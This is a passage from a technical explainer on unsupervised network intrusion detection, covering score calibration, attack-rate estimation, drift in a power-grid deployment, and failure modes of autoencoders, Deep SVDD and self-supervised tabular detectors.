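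A calibrated score of 0.999 means that about one in a thousand old normal flows scored higher, not that the flow has a 99.9% chance of being an attack. In the million-flow example, a threshold of 0.999 gives the false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and only 8% of the alarms are real. For classifiers, calibration usually means that about 80% of the predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 are correct, which can't be checked here without labelled attacks.

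Drift makes calibrated scores misleading too. If the mean normal score rises by 1, as in the bell-curve example, about 1.8% of normal flows get a calibrated score above 0.999. Without drift, the calibrated scores of normal flows are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a defender can detect drift by checking for departures from this even spread. OWAD sorts old and new scores into bins and tests whether the two histograms differ by more than chance would explain.

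Calibration also needs a lot of data when the false-alarm rate has to be very low. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) notes that 150 normal images cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate of 1% with 95% confidence. Even a threshold set at the highest of $n$ normal scores has a true false-alarm rate above 1% with probability $0.99^n$, which is 22% for 150 images and drops below 5% only at 299. For Axelsson's rate of one in 100,000, the same calculation requires about 300,000 normal items.

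These items must also be effectively independent. A busy network may produce 300,000 flows within hours, but many will belong to the same sessions, and none will capture weekend traffic or a monthly backup. Collecting data for longer gives a more varied sample, but its oldest flows may already be out of date.

### Can a defender estimate the new attack rate?

When only the attack rate has changed, a classifier trained on both attacks and normal data can help estimate the new rate. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a widely known method. In its hypothetical example, a pneumonia classifier is trained when 0.1% of patients have the disease, and some months later it classifies 5% of patients as having it. Combining that 5% with the classifier's error rates on labelled patients gives an estimate of the true share.

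With two classes, the calculation is short. If $a$ is the share of all flows that raise an alarm, then

$$a = \pi d + (1-\pi) f, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi = \frac{a-f}{d-f}.$$

For several classes, Lipton and colleagues solve a system of linear equations based on the classifier's confusion matrix, a table of how often it assigns items of each true class to each predicted class. Their method requires that each class look the same as before, that the training data include every class, and that the confusion matrix be invertible. With two classes, the matrix is invertible if $d$ and $f$ differ.

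In the million-flow example, the detector raises about 1,090 alarms. With $d = 90\%$ and $f = 0.1\%$, the formula correctly gives an attack rate of 0.01%, or 100 attacks.

A defender who trains an anomaly detector only on normal traffic has no labelled attacks from which to estimate the detection rate $d$. The same 1,090 alarms could mean about 90 attacks if the detector catches all of them, or about 900 if it catches one in ten. Labelled examples of old attacks don't solve this if the current attacks are of a new type, because the detection rate for the new type may be quite different.

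Drift in the normal data makes the estimate worse. If the false-alarm rate doubles to 0.2%, the detector raises about 2,090 alarms, and a defender who still uses the old rate in the formula gets about 1,210 attacks instead of 100. Even without drift, the old rate may not be accurate enough. If the defender measured it on 10,000 held-out flows, about ten of them raised an alarm, give or take three. An error of three in 10,000 is about 300 alarms per million flows, more than three times the 90 true alarms.

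Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, confirm that standard corrections break down when a new class appears, and propose a way to handle one. In the simplest case there is one known class, here normal traffic, and one new class, here attacks. Dividing the mixture formula by the density of normal traffic gives

$$\frac{P(x)}{P(x \mid \text{normal})} = (1-\pi) + \pi\,\frac{P(x \mid \text{attack})}{P(x \mid \text{normal})}.$$

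Where attacks never occur, the last term is zero and the ratio equals $1-\pi$. For example, if no attack looks like printer traffic, and printer traffic was 10% of normal flows and is now 9% of all flows, the ratio is 0.9 and the attack rate is 10%.

This method needs some type of normal traffic that attacks never imitate. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) states a related condition called irreducibility, which here means that the attack distribution can't be written as a mixture of the full normal distribution and another distribution. An attacker who hid a few malicious flows among many faithful copies of ordinary traffic would violate this condition.

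The result is correct only if normal traffic has not changed, as is also true of the minimum attack rate that Blanchard and colleagues estimate. More recent work, including *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025), makes the same assumption.

The method could measure a flood that makes up 90% of traffic, but not the few attacks on an ordinary day. With 100 attacks in a million flows, the expected number of printer flows falls from 100,000 to 99,990, but chance alone makes the number vary by about 300 from day to day.

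### Eighteen weeks on a power grid

Han and colleagues observed a fixed detector, DeepLog, in use at a large Chinese power-grid company, whose security system monitors the logs of servers, workstations and other equipment connected with its control system. They collected tens of millions of log entries from more than 20 devices over 18 weeks, from October 19, 2021 to February 20, 2022, and ran DeepLog separately on each device. An analyst checked which alarms were false.

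Han and colleagues report results for three devices and say that each of the other devices behaved like one of the three. The last column gives the count in week 18 when they updated the detector once with OWAD, in week 9.

| Device | False alarms, week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, no update | Week 18, after one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | No update |
| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
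| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

On device B, which belonged to a business platform, the number of users and their use of a file-transfer service changed dramatically. False alarms kept rising between weeks 9 and 18. Device C changed suddenly at about week 9, when a system update and reboot altered the order in which services ran. DeepLog learns the order of events, so a harmless reordering can produce many events that it did not predict. Operators also sometimes started legitimate services and forgot to close them.

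If an analyst needed one minute for each alarm, checking the 3,071 false alarms on device C would take 51 hours, though repeated alarms might go faster. Han and colleagues don't report how many log entries each device produced each week, so readers can't calculate false-alarm rates from the counts. On device B, false alarms rose 37-fold in 18 weeks. If the number of log entries stayed constant, the false-alarm rate also rose 37-fold, but if additional users increased the entries tenfold, the rate rose less than fourfold. Growth in log volume is a less plausible explanation for device C, because a new order of services is unlikely to produce 45 times as many entries.

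Han and colleagues' statistical test compares the share of scores in each bin, so it doesn't depend directly on the number of log entries. It found a clear shift on devices B and C in both weeks but none on device A, which they treat as stable, although its false alarms rose more than fivefold. Device A may simply have produced more log entries, but the test could also have missed a real increase in the false-alarm rate, because OWAD uses only five bins by default. If the rate rose from 0.1% to 0.5%, for example, only an extra 0.4% of entries would have crossed the threshold, which would hardly change such a coarse histogram. A stable overall distribution is therefore weak evidence that the threshold still works.

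The effect of the update is easier to judge, because the counts with and without it both cover week 18. If both counts come from the same log entries, log volume doesn't affect the comparison, and the update cut the false-alarm rate by a factor of 11 on device B and 32 on device C. Han and colleagues report labelling effort only for device A, which had no detected shift. An operator there spent about half an hour on roughly 200 log entries.

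The grid data contained no confirmed attacks or other true anomalies, so the detection rate could not be measured at any point. A detector can reduce false alarms by accepting almost everything as normal, so the false-alarm counts alone can't rule out that the updated detectors missed more attacks.

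## Autoencoders rebuild some attacks and fail to rebuild new normal data

In the bell-curve example, the threshold went out of date but the ranking of flows stayed good. An autoencoder can also get the ranking wrong and give an attack a lower score than any normal flow. The usual anomaly score is the reconstruction loss, the mean squared error between an input with $n$ features and its rebuilt version. This loss is the square of Kitsune's score, so both put items in the same order. Training makes the loss small on normal data, and the defender then uses it to score new items.

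Detecting anomalies by reconstruction error relies on the autoencoder rebuilding normal data well and anomalies badly. *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective* (Cai, Chen and Cheng, 2024) states these two premises for medical images. Training supports the first premise only for data like the training data, so it can fail when normal data change. Training doesn't enforce the second, because the training loss involves no anomalies. A network that copied every input unchanged would have a perfect training loss but couldn't detect any anomalies.

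Both premises can hold fairly well in the laboratory. *A Case Study on Using Deep Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (2019) trained an autoencoder on normal flows from CIC-IDS2017 and found higher errors on malicious flows, with only 89 false alarms, a rate of 0.013%. Results vary more between individual attacks. On the same dataset, *Utilising Deep Learning Techniques for Effective Zero-Day Attack Detection* (2020) tested an autoencoder that compresses 18 features into 9. It caught at least 92% of the flows in two flooding attacks, but did much worse on botnet traffic, SQL injection (database commands typed into a web form) and an attack that ties up a server with slow requests. Lowering the threshold from 0.15 to 0.05 caught more attacks but raised the false-alarm rate from about 5% to 19%. The normal test flows came from a random split, so these errors occurred without any drift.

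### Zero error far from the training data

In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes (2025) revisit a proof based on work from the 1980s. The proof starts with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the $d$ directions in which the training data vary most and rebuilds each item from those directions alone. We subtract the training mean from the data, write each item as a row vector $x$, and put the directions in the columns of a matrix $V$. The columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so $V^TV = I$. The rebuilt version of $x$ is $xVV^T$.

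1. Pick any $d$ numbers, write them as a row vector $c$, and let $a = cV^T$. This point lies on the plane that the $d$ directions span (a line if $d=1$).
2. PCA rebuilds $a$ as $aVV^T = cV^TVV^T = cV^T = a$, so its error is zero.
3. Project the training data onto the plane, start at the outer edge of the projections, and move $a$ outwards along the plane. Each training item is at least as far from $a$ as its projection is, so $a$ can be as far from all of them as we like.
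4. Step 2 still applies to the new $a$, so its error is still zero.

A linear autoencoder multiplies its input by one matrix to encode it and by another to decode it. If training reaches the lowest possible loss, the encoder is $VC$ for some invertible matrix $C$, and the decoder is $C^{-1}V^T$. $C$ and $C^{-1}$ cancel, leaving $VV^T$, so the proof for PCA also applies. Extra linear layers make no difference, because multiplying by several matrices in a row is the same as multiplying by their product.

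The same algebra applies to any other point $x$, which has a part along the plane and a part $x_\perp$ at right angles to it. The autoencoder keeps the first part and discards the second, so the error is $\lVert x_\perp\rVert^2/n$, no matter how far the point lies along the plane.

### A missed attack and a false alarm from one model

Suppose a detector uses two features, the megabytes a flow sends and the megabytes it receives. In training, every normal flow sent as much as it received, up to 5 megabytes each way, so the data lie on the line through (0,0) and (1,1). A linear autoencoder trained on these flows, with a single number in its bottleneck (the narrow middle layer), replaces both features with their average.

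| Flow | What it really is | Rebuilt version | Mean squared error | Distance to nearest training flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,2) | old normal traffic | (2,2) | 0 | 0 |
| (8,8) | normal traffic that has grown | (8,8) | 0 | 4.2 |
| (100,100) | attack | (100,100) | 0 | 134 |
| (1,3) | new, harmless application | (2,2) | 1 | 1.4 |

The attack is about 95 times as far from the training data as the new application, but the autoencoder rebuilds the attack perfectly. With a threshold of 0.5, the model misses the attack and raises a false alarm on the application. Changing the threshold can't fix both errors, because the harmless application has a higher anomaly score than the attack.

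A rule that flags any point with a feature outside its training range would catch this attack, but it would also flag (8,8), which the autoencoder correctly accepts. Clipping each feature to its training range before scoring would be worse, because it would turn the attack into (5,5), an ordinary point.

### How drift changes the error

If every normal flow shifts by the same vector $\delta$, the mean error of the linear autoencoder rises by $\lVert\delta_\perp\rVert^2/n$, where $\delta_\perp$ is the part of the shift perpendicular to the plane. The plane does not extend in the direction of a feature that was constant in training, so any change in that feature adds its full square to the sum in the numerator. Suppose a third feature records whether a flow uses a certain protocol, and its value was always 0 in training. When the company adopts the protocol, the autoencoder rebuilds an otherwise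 ordinary flow (2,2,1) as (2,2,0), with an error of 1/3. A flow of (50,50,0) still has an error of 0.

Rescaling can make this far more extreme. Designers often divide each feature by its standard deviation in the training data. If a feature with a standard deviation of 0.01 in training later moves by 1, the rescaled change is 100. In a detector with 82 features, like Zaro's, that one feature could add $100^2/82$, or about 122, to the mean squared error, whereas a shift of one standard deviation in any single feature adds at most about 0.012. If a feature was constant in training, rescaling would mean dividing by zero, so designers may drop it, and the detector then can't react when it changes.

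An autoencoder may therefore give its highest anomaly scores to harmless new traffic, such as the first use of a protocol, and miss a huge increase in a familiar kind of traffic.

### Do nonlinear networks avoid the problem?

Practical autoencoders are nonlinear, and many use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Bouman and Heskes show that these autoencoders can fail in the same way as linear ones. When the normal data lie on the diagonal, a simple ReLU autoencoder can use the same weights as the linear one, plus a constant that keeps the unit's input positive for every training item. The unit is then also on at (100,100), so the network still rebuilds that point perfectly. The error does grow far enough in the opposite direction, where the unit switches off and every input gets the same output. They explain larger networks similarly. Beyond the edge of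 the training data, there may be no more units to switch on or off, in which case the network behaves like a linear one.

They tested this on small two-dimensional datasets: one bell-shaped cloud of 100 points, two such clouds, and 100 points scattered around a parabola. Most of the autoencoders had layers of 2, 5, 1, 5 and 2 units, and a deeper one for the parabola had 2, 100, 20, 1, 20, 100 and 2. With ReLU units, autoencoders trained on the single cloud or the parabola had errors below 0.1 in regions well outside the data. For the single cloud, the error there was lower than in much of the area the normal data occupied. With two clouds, the error was low in a region between them.

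Sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs, removed the distant region for the single cloud. With two clouds, a band between them still had lower errors than many normal points. Deep networks of sigmoid units are also hard to train.

Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) follow up on this work with a geometric explanation in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* Suppose mail flows have the form $(t,0,0)$ and backup flows the form $(0,t,0)$. A linear autoencoder that rebuilds both kinds perfectly must also rebuild their sums, such as $(3,4,0)$, even if no normal flow looks like that. A linear autoencoder with only one number in its bottleneck can't rebuild both kinds and may raise false alarms on one of them. A nonlinear network could in principle rebuild only points on these two lines, but the ordinary training loss doesn't require it to.

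### Evidence from images and particle physics

Bouman and Heskes also trained a convolutional autoencoder, a type designed for images, on the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7 from the MNIST dataset. It compresses each image to two numbers, so they could search the whole space of codes for images that it rebuilds well but that don't resemble the training data. They decoded a grid of points into images, passed these images through the autoencoder and measured the reconstruction error. One image that resembled no digit had an error of 0.014, while the best-rebuilt training image had an error of 8.47. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so these figures must be sums over pixels, not means. When they trained on 0s and 1s instead, they found a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for the training images.

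This proves that such images exist, but not that they are common. The decoder produced them, so they are probably unusually easy to rebuild. Bouman and Heskes found that the problem depended on the choice of digits and on the random starting weights, and that low-error regions could vanish after one round of training and return after the next. One region contained slanted 1s, which a user would want the autoencoder to accept. When Yamaç and colleagues reproduced the model for 4, 5 and 7 and tested it on the other real digits, its AUROC was 86.6%, so it still ranked most pairs of normal and anomalous digits correctly.

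Real images can give much worse results, though. Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, trained autoencoders on nine of the ten digits and treated the tenth as the anomaly. When the tenth digit was 1, the AUROC was only 13%, probably because the network could assemble a 1 from the strokes of other digits. In another test, an autoencoder trained on the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset had an AUROC of 0.6% on plain grey images. It rebuilt almost every grey image better than the normal photographs, because a grey image is simple and there is little to get wrong. Some attacks are simple too, such as connection attempts that transfer no data, but none of these experiments tested whether autoencoders rebuild them well.

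Flow records have more in common with the data in *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (CMS Collaboration, 2025). Physicists on CMS, an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, were looking for unusual jets (sprays of particles) that might contain dark matter. They described each simulated jet by eight numbers and trained an autoencoder on normal jets, which came from events with top quarks. The AUROC rose early in training, then fell to about 50% as the network became better at rebuilding the normal jets, so the training loss alone would not have shown the decline.

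### Copying and narrow bottlenecks

One proposed cause is that the network learns to copy its input. *BoRAD* (2026) calls this the "identity shortcut" and attributes it to excess capacity. Copying seems to happen when nothing restricts the information passing through the network. *Quasi-Binarized Autoencoders* (Hanaoka, Nakao and colleagues, 2026) tested a large autoencoder on seven sets of medical images and found a mean AUROC of 59% without an effective bottleneck and 80.5% with one.

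But copying can't explain every failure. Cai and colleagues argue that a network can't copy all its inputs if the bottleneck is less than half as wide as the layers on either side. For the linear bottleneck layers they consider, any bottleneck narrower than its neighbours prevents full copying, because a matrix product that passes through $d$ numbers has rank at most $d$. The autoencoder in the two-feature example has such a bottleneck and doesn't copy (1,3), yet it rebuilds (100,100) perfectly. Bouman and Heskes used a two-number bottleneck in their image tests to rule out copying.

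Making the bottleneck narrower still is an obvious remedy, but the best width depends on the data. Cai and colleagues measured these AUROCs on chest X-rays and brain scans:

| Numbers in the bottleneck | Chest X-rays (RSNA) | Brain scans (Brain Tumor) |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 60.5% | 86.5% |
| 32 | 62.8% | 87.1% |
| 16 | 67.5% | 85.9% |
| 4 | 72.9% | 70.8% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 36.6% |

A bottleneck width of 4 is best for the X-rays but lowers performance by 16 percentage points on the brain scans, and a defender without labelled anomalies can't make this comparison. The CMS Collaboration reduced its bottleneck from six numbers to as few as two without improving detection, while Yamaç and colleagues raised the AUROC on the digit test from 86.6% to 89.3% by widening theirs from two to nine. Width is a poor measure of compression because a single real number can in principle carry unlimited information.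 Hanaoka and colleagues limit the information directly by squeezing each value into the range 0 to 1 and adding random noise, but the best amount of noise still varied between datasets.

A narrower bottleneck also does not help an autoencoder rebuild new normal data. In a linear autoencoder, it increases the number of directions in which a harmless change adds to the reconstruction error.

### Hidden inputs, memories and unusual codes

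*Enhancing Robustness Against Adversarial Examples in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2020) proposes hiding part of each flow and having the autoencoder fill in the gaps, which it should do badly for malicious traffic. But the gaps are easy to fill if the attack preserves the usual relations between features. For example, a network that sees only the first number in (100,100) could still predict the second. In tests by Yoon and colleagues, a related method, the denoising autoencoder, did no better than a plain autoencoder on the held-out 1s.

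Memory modules store typical patterns from the normal training data and build every output from them. This makes items far from all the stored patterns harder to rebuild, but Yoon and colleagues object that it can also increase the error on normal items, because the network generalises less. Bouman and Heskes make the same objection and add that these networks are more complicated to train. In tests by Cai and colleagues, a memory module raised the AUROC on chest X-rays from 67.5% to 69.6%, but lowered it from 82.6% to 63.9% on a second set of brain scans. Drift is likely to be a particular problem for memory modules, since the memory contains only old patterns.

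A detector can also check whether an item's code, the compressed version in the bottleneck, is far from the codes of normal items. In the two-feature example, this classifies both difficult flows correctly. If the code is the average of the two features, the attack has a code of 100, well outside the training range of 0 to 5, and the harmless (1,3) has a code of 2. But an attack at (0,4) would also have a code of 2, so the detector would also need the reconstruction error, which brings back the false alarm on (1,3). Codes can also be misleading when there are several kinds of normal data. Bouman and Heskes found their blend of 0 and 1 where the codes of the two digits meet, and concluded that distance between codes is not always reliable.

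In *Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data*, Diop and Plantevit (2026) design a bottleneck in which each unit measures how well an item fits inside a box, which has a learned range for every feature. Items far enough outside all the boxes get almost the same code whatever their values, so the network can't rebuild them accurately. Diop and Plantevit prove a minimum error for such an item, but only if that item is out of range in *every* feature that the boxes restrict. The proof could cover the attack at (100,100), but probably not one that is unusual in two features out of 82. The proof also needs a restricted decoder, which they did not use for their main accuracy results.

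### Normalized autoencoders

Yoon and colleagues address the missing second premise directly. Their normalized autoencoder turns the reconstruction loss $\mathcal{L}(x)$ into a probability density,

$$p_\theta(x) = \frac{1}{\Omega_\theta}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\mathcal{L}(x)}{T}\right), \qquad \Omega_\theta = \int \exp\!\left(-\frac{\mathcal{L}(x)}{T}\right)dx,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $T$ is a positive constant. Items with a low error have a high density. The total probability must be 1, so the network can't give a low error to everything. The linear autoencoder in the two-feature example breaks this rule. Its loss is $(x_1-x_2)^2/4$, which is zero along an infinite line, so $\Omega_\theta$ is infinite and there is no valid density.

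Each training step lowers the error on normal items and raises it on items sampled from $p_\theta$, which are items the network currently rebuilds well. If the network rebuilds (100,100), the sampling should eventually produce points like it, and training will then raise their error. The two effects balance when the sampled items have the same distribution as the training data.

In their tests, the AUROC rose from 13% to 92% for the held-out 1s, from 68% to 96% on average over the ten digits, and from 0.6% to 96% for the grey images. But the method depends on good sampling. The usual techniques move a point towards lower error in small random steps, and may never reach a distant region that the network rebuilds well. With two standard versions, the AUROC for the 1s was only 10% and 11%. Yoon and colleagues got the higher scores by starting the search from images that the decoder can produce.

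When the CMS Collaboration used the method, the training loss diverged at first. A modified loss fixed this, but after about 4,000 rounds of training the network began to rebuild anomalies again, and this could not be detected from the loss. The physicists then trained the network to minimise the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much work it would take to reshape the distribution of sampled items into that of the training data. This gave stable training and good detection without a narrow bottleneck, but training could take up to ten times as long.

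Yamaç and colleagues slightly disturb normal items instead of sampling from the model, and train the network to produce output close to the original and away from the disturbed version. This training, a second autoencoder that works on the codes of the first, and two smaller changes together raised the AUROC on the digit test to 92.9%. Their guarantee covers only disturbances like those used in training. On their standard benchmarks, they also used labelled anomalies, which a defender may not have, to help choose the final model.

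None of this solves the problem of new normal data. Even a perfect normalized autoencoder learns only the old distribution, so it would still raise an alarm on (1,3). It would probably also raise one on (8,8), the harmless growth in traffic that the plain autoencoder accepted. Before relying on a trained autoencoder, Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for unusual inputs that it rebuilds with low error. A defender can do this without labelled attacks. A similar search can't find future false alarms, because the high error on (1,3) is a mistake only if such flows turn out to be harmless.

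## One-class and self-supervised detectors rely on features chosen for the old data

An autoencoder's training loss includes every feature of a flow because the autoencoder has to rebuild them all. Most one-class and self-supervised detectors instead compute new numbers from the flow, called learned features, and training determines which properties of the flow these numbers reflect. An attack can't raise the score if it changes only properties that training discarded, and harmless changes in the properties it kept can cause false alarms.

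### Deep SVDD step by step

*Deep One-Class Classification* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2018) introduced Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description), the best-known deep one-class detector. Deep SVDD builds on an older method that finds the smallest sphere around most of the training data.

1. The designer chooses an encoder $\phi$, a neural network that turns a feature vector $x$ into a point. Ruff and colleagues first trained an autoencoder and kept its encoding half as a starting point.
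2. The encoder processes some training data once, and the mean of its outputs becomes the centre $c$. The centre stays fixed from then on.
3. Training adjusts the encoder's weights $W$ to minimise
$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert\phi(x_i)-c\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert W\rVert^2,$$
where $n$ is the number of training items. The first term is the mean squared distance to the centre, and the second is a very small penalty on large weights.
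4. The anomaly score of a new item is $s(x)=\lVert\phi(x)-c\rVert^2$.

Another version lets a chosen share of the training items lie outside the sphere, in case some of them are unrecognised anomalies.

Ruff and colleagues tested the method on images, treating one class as normal and the other nine as anomalies. Its average AUROC over the ten handwritten digits was about 95%, compared with 90% for an autoencoder. On colour photographs it was only about 65%, no better than the older method without a neural network.

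### Collapse to a constant

An encoder that outputs $c$ for every input achieves a perfect loss but is useless for detection, because attacks get the same zero distance as the training data. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse and prove that several common design choices allow it.

If training can move the centre $c$, it can set all the weights to zero, so that every input gets the same output, and move $c$ to that output. Even if $c$ is fixed, the encoder can collapse this way if its layers have bias terms, which are constants added to a layer's result, because the weights can go to zero while the biases produce $c$. Units with a bounded output, such as sigmoid units, can act as a bias. If some feature is positive in every training flow, a large weight on it pushes a sigmoid unit's output close to 1 for all of them.

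Ruff and colleagues therefore fix $c$ away from the output of the all-zero network, leave out bias terms and use unbounded units such as ReLU. But flow records can still supply a constant. Suppose every training flow used TCP, the most common transport protocol, so the column for TCP was always 1. Even without a bias term, the encoder can multiply this column by $c$ and ignore all the others, which gives every training flow a distance of zero. The detector would miss every attack over TCP and raise an alarm on every flow that used another protocol, harmful or not. Removing constant columns isn't enough, because the columns for a category such as the service always add up to 1.

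*Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) argues that one of these rules, leaving out bias terms, may produce worse features. It proposes also training the network on several classification tasks with random labels, which it cannot learn if its output is constant. This forces the encoder to keep some differences between training items, though not necessarily the ones that would reveal an attack. In their 2020 review, Ruff and colleagues called how to prevent collapse a recurring question, and *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) still lists collapse among the method's weaknesses, along with the heuristic choice of centre.

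### A weighted sum of two features

Even without a full collapse, an encoder can nearly ignore some features. Suppose that a detector uses two features of each flow, the megabytes sent ($x_1$) and the time needed to set up the connection, in units of 10 milliseconds ($x_2$). Both have a mean of 1 in training, but the standard deviation is 1 for megabytes and only 0.1 for set-up time, and the two are uncorrelated. The encoder is a weighted sum, $\phi(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, with no bias term, and the centre is 1. Without the small weight penalty, the expected loss is

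$$(w_1+w_2-1)^2+w_1^2+0.01\,w_2^2.$$

The first term is small when the average output is close to the centre, which requires the weights to add up to about 1. The other two terms measure the spread of the outputs. A given weight on megabytes adds 100 times as much spread as the same weight on set-up time. Setting both derivatives to zero gives $w_1=1/102$ and $w_2=100/102$, so nearly all the weight goes to set-up time, the feature that barely varied.

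| Flow | Megabytes sent | Set-up time | Output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average normal flow | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |
| Normal flow with a slightly slow set-up | 1 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0.035 |
| Attack that steals files | 21 | 1 | 1.19 | 0.035 |
| Normal flow after a server moves further away | 1 | 1.5 | 1.48 | 0.23 |

The attack is 20 standard deviations from the mean in megabytes sent, but it gets the same score as a normal flow that is only two standard deviations from the mean in set-up time. If set-up times follow a bell curve, a threshold of 0.1 gives a false alarm on about one normal flow in 700. After the server moves, the same threshold gives false alarms on about 95% of normal flows and still misses the attack.

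Dividing each feature by its standard deviation would not help, because training would adjust the weights to produce the same outputs. Subtracting the means as well would be worse, because the average output would then be zero whatever the weights. The best solution would be to set both weights to zero, which would give every flow the same score. Adding outputs to a linear encoder would not help either, since each would be a multiple of the same weighted sum. Nonlinear encoders can compute more kinds of functions, so a real Deep SVDD network may show the tendency in this example only partly.

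The detector in this example can make the same two mistakes as the linear autoencoder. Suppose the designer subtracts the means, sets the centre to 0 and prevents collapse by fixing the length of the weight vector at 1. The loss is then the variance of the output, so the best weights point in the direction in which the training data varied least. For the earlier flows that sent as much as they received, this makes the output proportional to the difference between the two amounts. The attack at (100,100) therefore gets a score of 0 and the harmless application at (1,3) a score of 2.

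A detector can sensibly rely on directions in which normal data vary little, as long as normal data stay the same. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) examined the 512 learned features of an image classifier. The classifier labelled 94.1% of images correctly using only the nine directions with the most variance, but only 20.5% using the rest. Unusual images varied more than ordinary ones in the remaining directions too, so a detector can use information that the classifier doesn't need.

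The same sensitivity is a disadvantage when the data drift. *Which principal components are most sensitive to distributional changes?* (2019) analysed data with two features. The principal component with less variance responded more strongly when one mean changed, one variance grew or the correlation changed. The other component was more sensitive mainly when one variance shrank. These results apply whether the change comes from an intruder or a new server.

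### Predicting hidden features

Dragoi and colleagues adapted BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words, to the Kyoto flow records. They turned each of a record's 14 features into one "word" from a fixed vocabulary. During training, they hid each feature with a probability of 15%, or about two per record, and the model learned to predict the hidden values from the visible ones. Their model is small, with about 340,000 weights, and was not pretrained on text.

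To score a flow, the model repeats the hiding $n=10$ times. If $M_i$ is the set of features hidden in round $i$, the score is

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\in M_i}\bigl(1-P(x_j\mid \text{visible features})\bigr).$$

Suppose one round hides the service and the number of bytes returned in the mail record. If the model assigns a probability of 90% to "SMTP" and 30% to the correct bin for the bytes, that round contributes 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8. Any given feature has about a 20% chance ($0.85^{10}$) of staying visible in all ten rounds, and an odd value in that feature then matters only through its effect on the other predictions.

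The model learns which values tend to occur together, and how common each value is when the others give little guidance. If the company encrypts its mail, the monitoring software may record the service as "ssl" instead of "smtp". Mail-like sizes rarely occurred with "ssl" in training, so harmless mail gets higher scores. A change in how often familiar values occur can also raise the false-alarm rate. DNS rose from 4% of the Kyoto traffic in 2013 to 37% in 2014. A model that had learned the 4% rate would give a hidden "dns" a low probability whenever the other features were uninformative, and DNS flows would now be about nine times as common.

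An attack gets a low score if its features are easy to predict from each other. One attack in the sample records, a DNS connection that transferred no data, has zeros in ten of its 14 features. A model that has seen many short, empty connections could probably fill in most of those zeros. Dragoi and colleagues also point out, without testing it, that when features are unrelated, the model may have nothing useful to learn and may pick up quirks of the training data instead.

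### Values that were absent from training

Vocabulary-based models usually replace any value outside their vocabulary, such as the name of a new service, with a single "unknown" token. Dragoi and colleagues warn that this token may be easier to predict than the value it replaces, and that the share of unseen values probably grows with time. A model could then appear to cope well with later traffic because it predicts "unknown" correctly.

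How much a new service adds to the anomaly score depends on the training data. Suppose the designer keeps the 50 most common services and replaces the rest with "unknown". The model may learn that odd-looking flows often have an unknown service, and give this token a probability of 60% for such flows. An attack on a new service then adds only 0.4 to the score when the service is hidden, even though that service never occurred in training. If "unknown" never occurs in training, its probability will be close to zero, and every new service will add almost 1, including the company's new backup service. In either case, the model can't distinguish one unseen service from another.

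Dragoi and colleagues avoided the unknown token by fixing the vocabulary in advance. Their bins for durations and byte counts cover the whole range of each feature, so every later value has a token. But the model will have learned to give a very low probability to any bin that was empty in training. Binning can also harm detectors that don't need a vocabulary. When Dragoi and colleagues gave an autoencoder the original durations and byte counts instead of the binned ones, its AUROC on traffic from 2011 to 2013 rose from 44% to 87%. A one-class support vector machine (SVM), an older kind of detector, scored about 71% either way.

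### Matching a flow's parts

Internal contrastive learning, which Shenkar and Wolf (2022) proposed in *Anomaly Detection for Tabular Data with Internal Contrastive Learning*, replaces prediction with matching. It cuts a small window of neighbouring features, $a_j$, out of the feature vector and leaves the remainder, $b_j$. One network, $g$, turns windows into points, and another, $f$, does the same for remainders. Training brings each remainder close to its own window and pushes it away from the flow's other windows. The score is the average matching loss over all $m$ windows,

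$$s(x)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}-\log\frac{\exp\bigl(g(a_j)\cdot f(b_j)/t\bigr)}{\sum_{l=1}^{m}\exp\bigl(g(a_l)\cdot f(b_j)/t\bigr)},$$

where $t$ is a small positive constant.

Xu's *Source code for deepod.models.tabular.icl*, which is partly based on Shenkar and Wolf's code, uses two-feature windows when records have at most 40 features. A Kyoto record with 14 features has 13 such windows. The score is 0 if the networks match every window correctly and with certainty. If they assign equal probability to all 13, the score is $\log 13$, or about 2.6, and confident mistakes raise it further.

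The networks learn how a few features, called a window, depend on the others. For example, larger transfers take longer, so the byte counts help identify the window that contains the duration. If the company's internet connection becomes ten times faster, the old relation between size and duration no longer holds, and ordinary downloads may get high anomaly scores. An intruder who uploads stolen files over the old connection would preserve the relation and might get a low score.

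Column order also matters, although it is usually arbitrary. Bytes sent and bytes returned are next to each other in the Kyoto records, so one window contains both. The networks can't use either number to match that window, but they could if the columns were in a different order.

### Learned transformations

Some image detectors rotate or crop each picture and learn to recognise which change was made. Useful ways to transform a flow record are less obvious. *Neural Transformation Learning for Deep Anomaly Detection Beyond Images* (Qiu, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2021) therefore proposes a detector that learns its own transformations.

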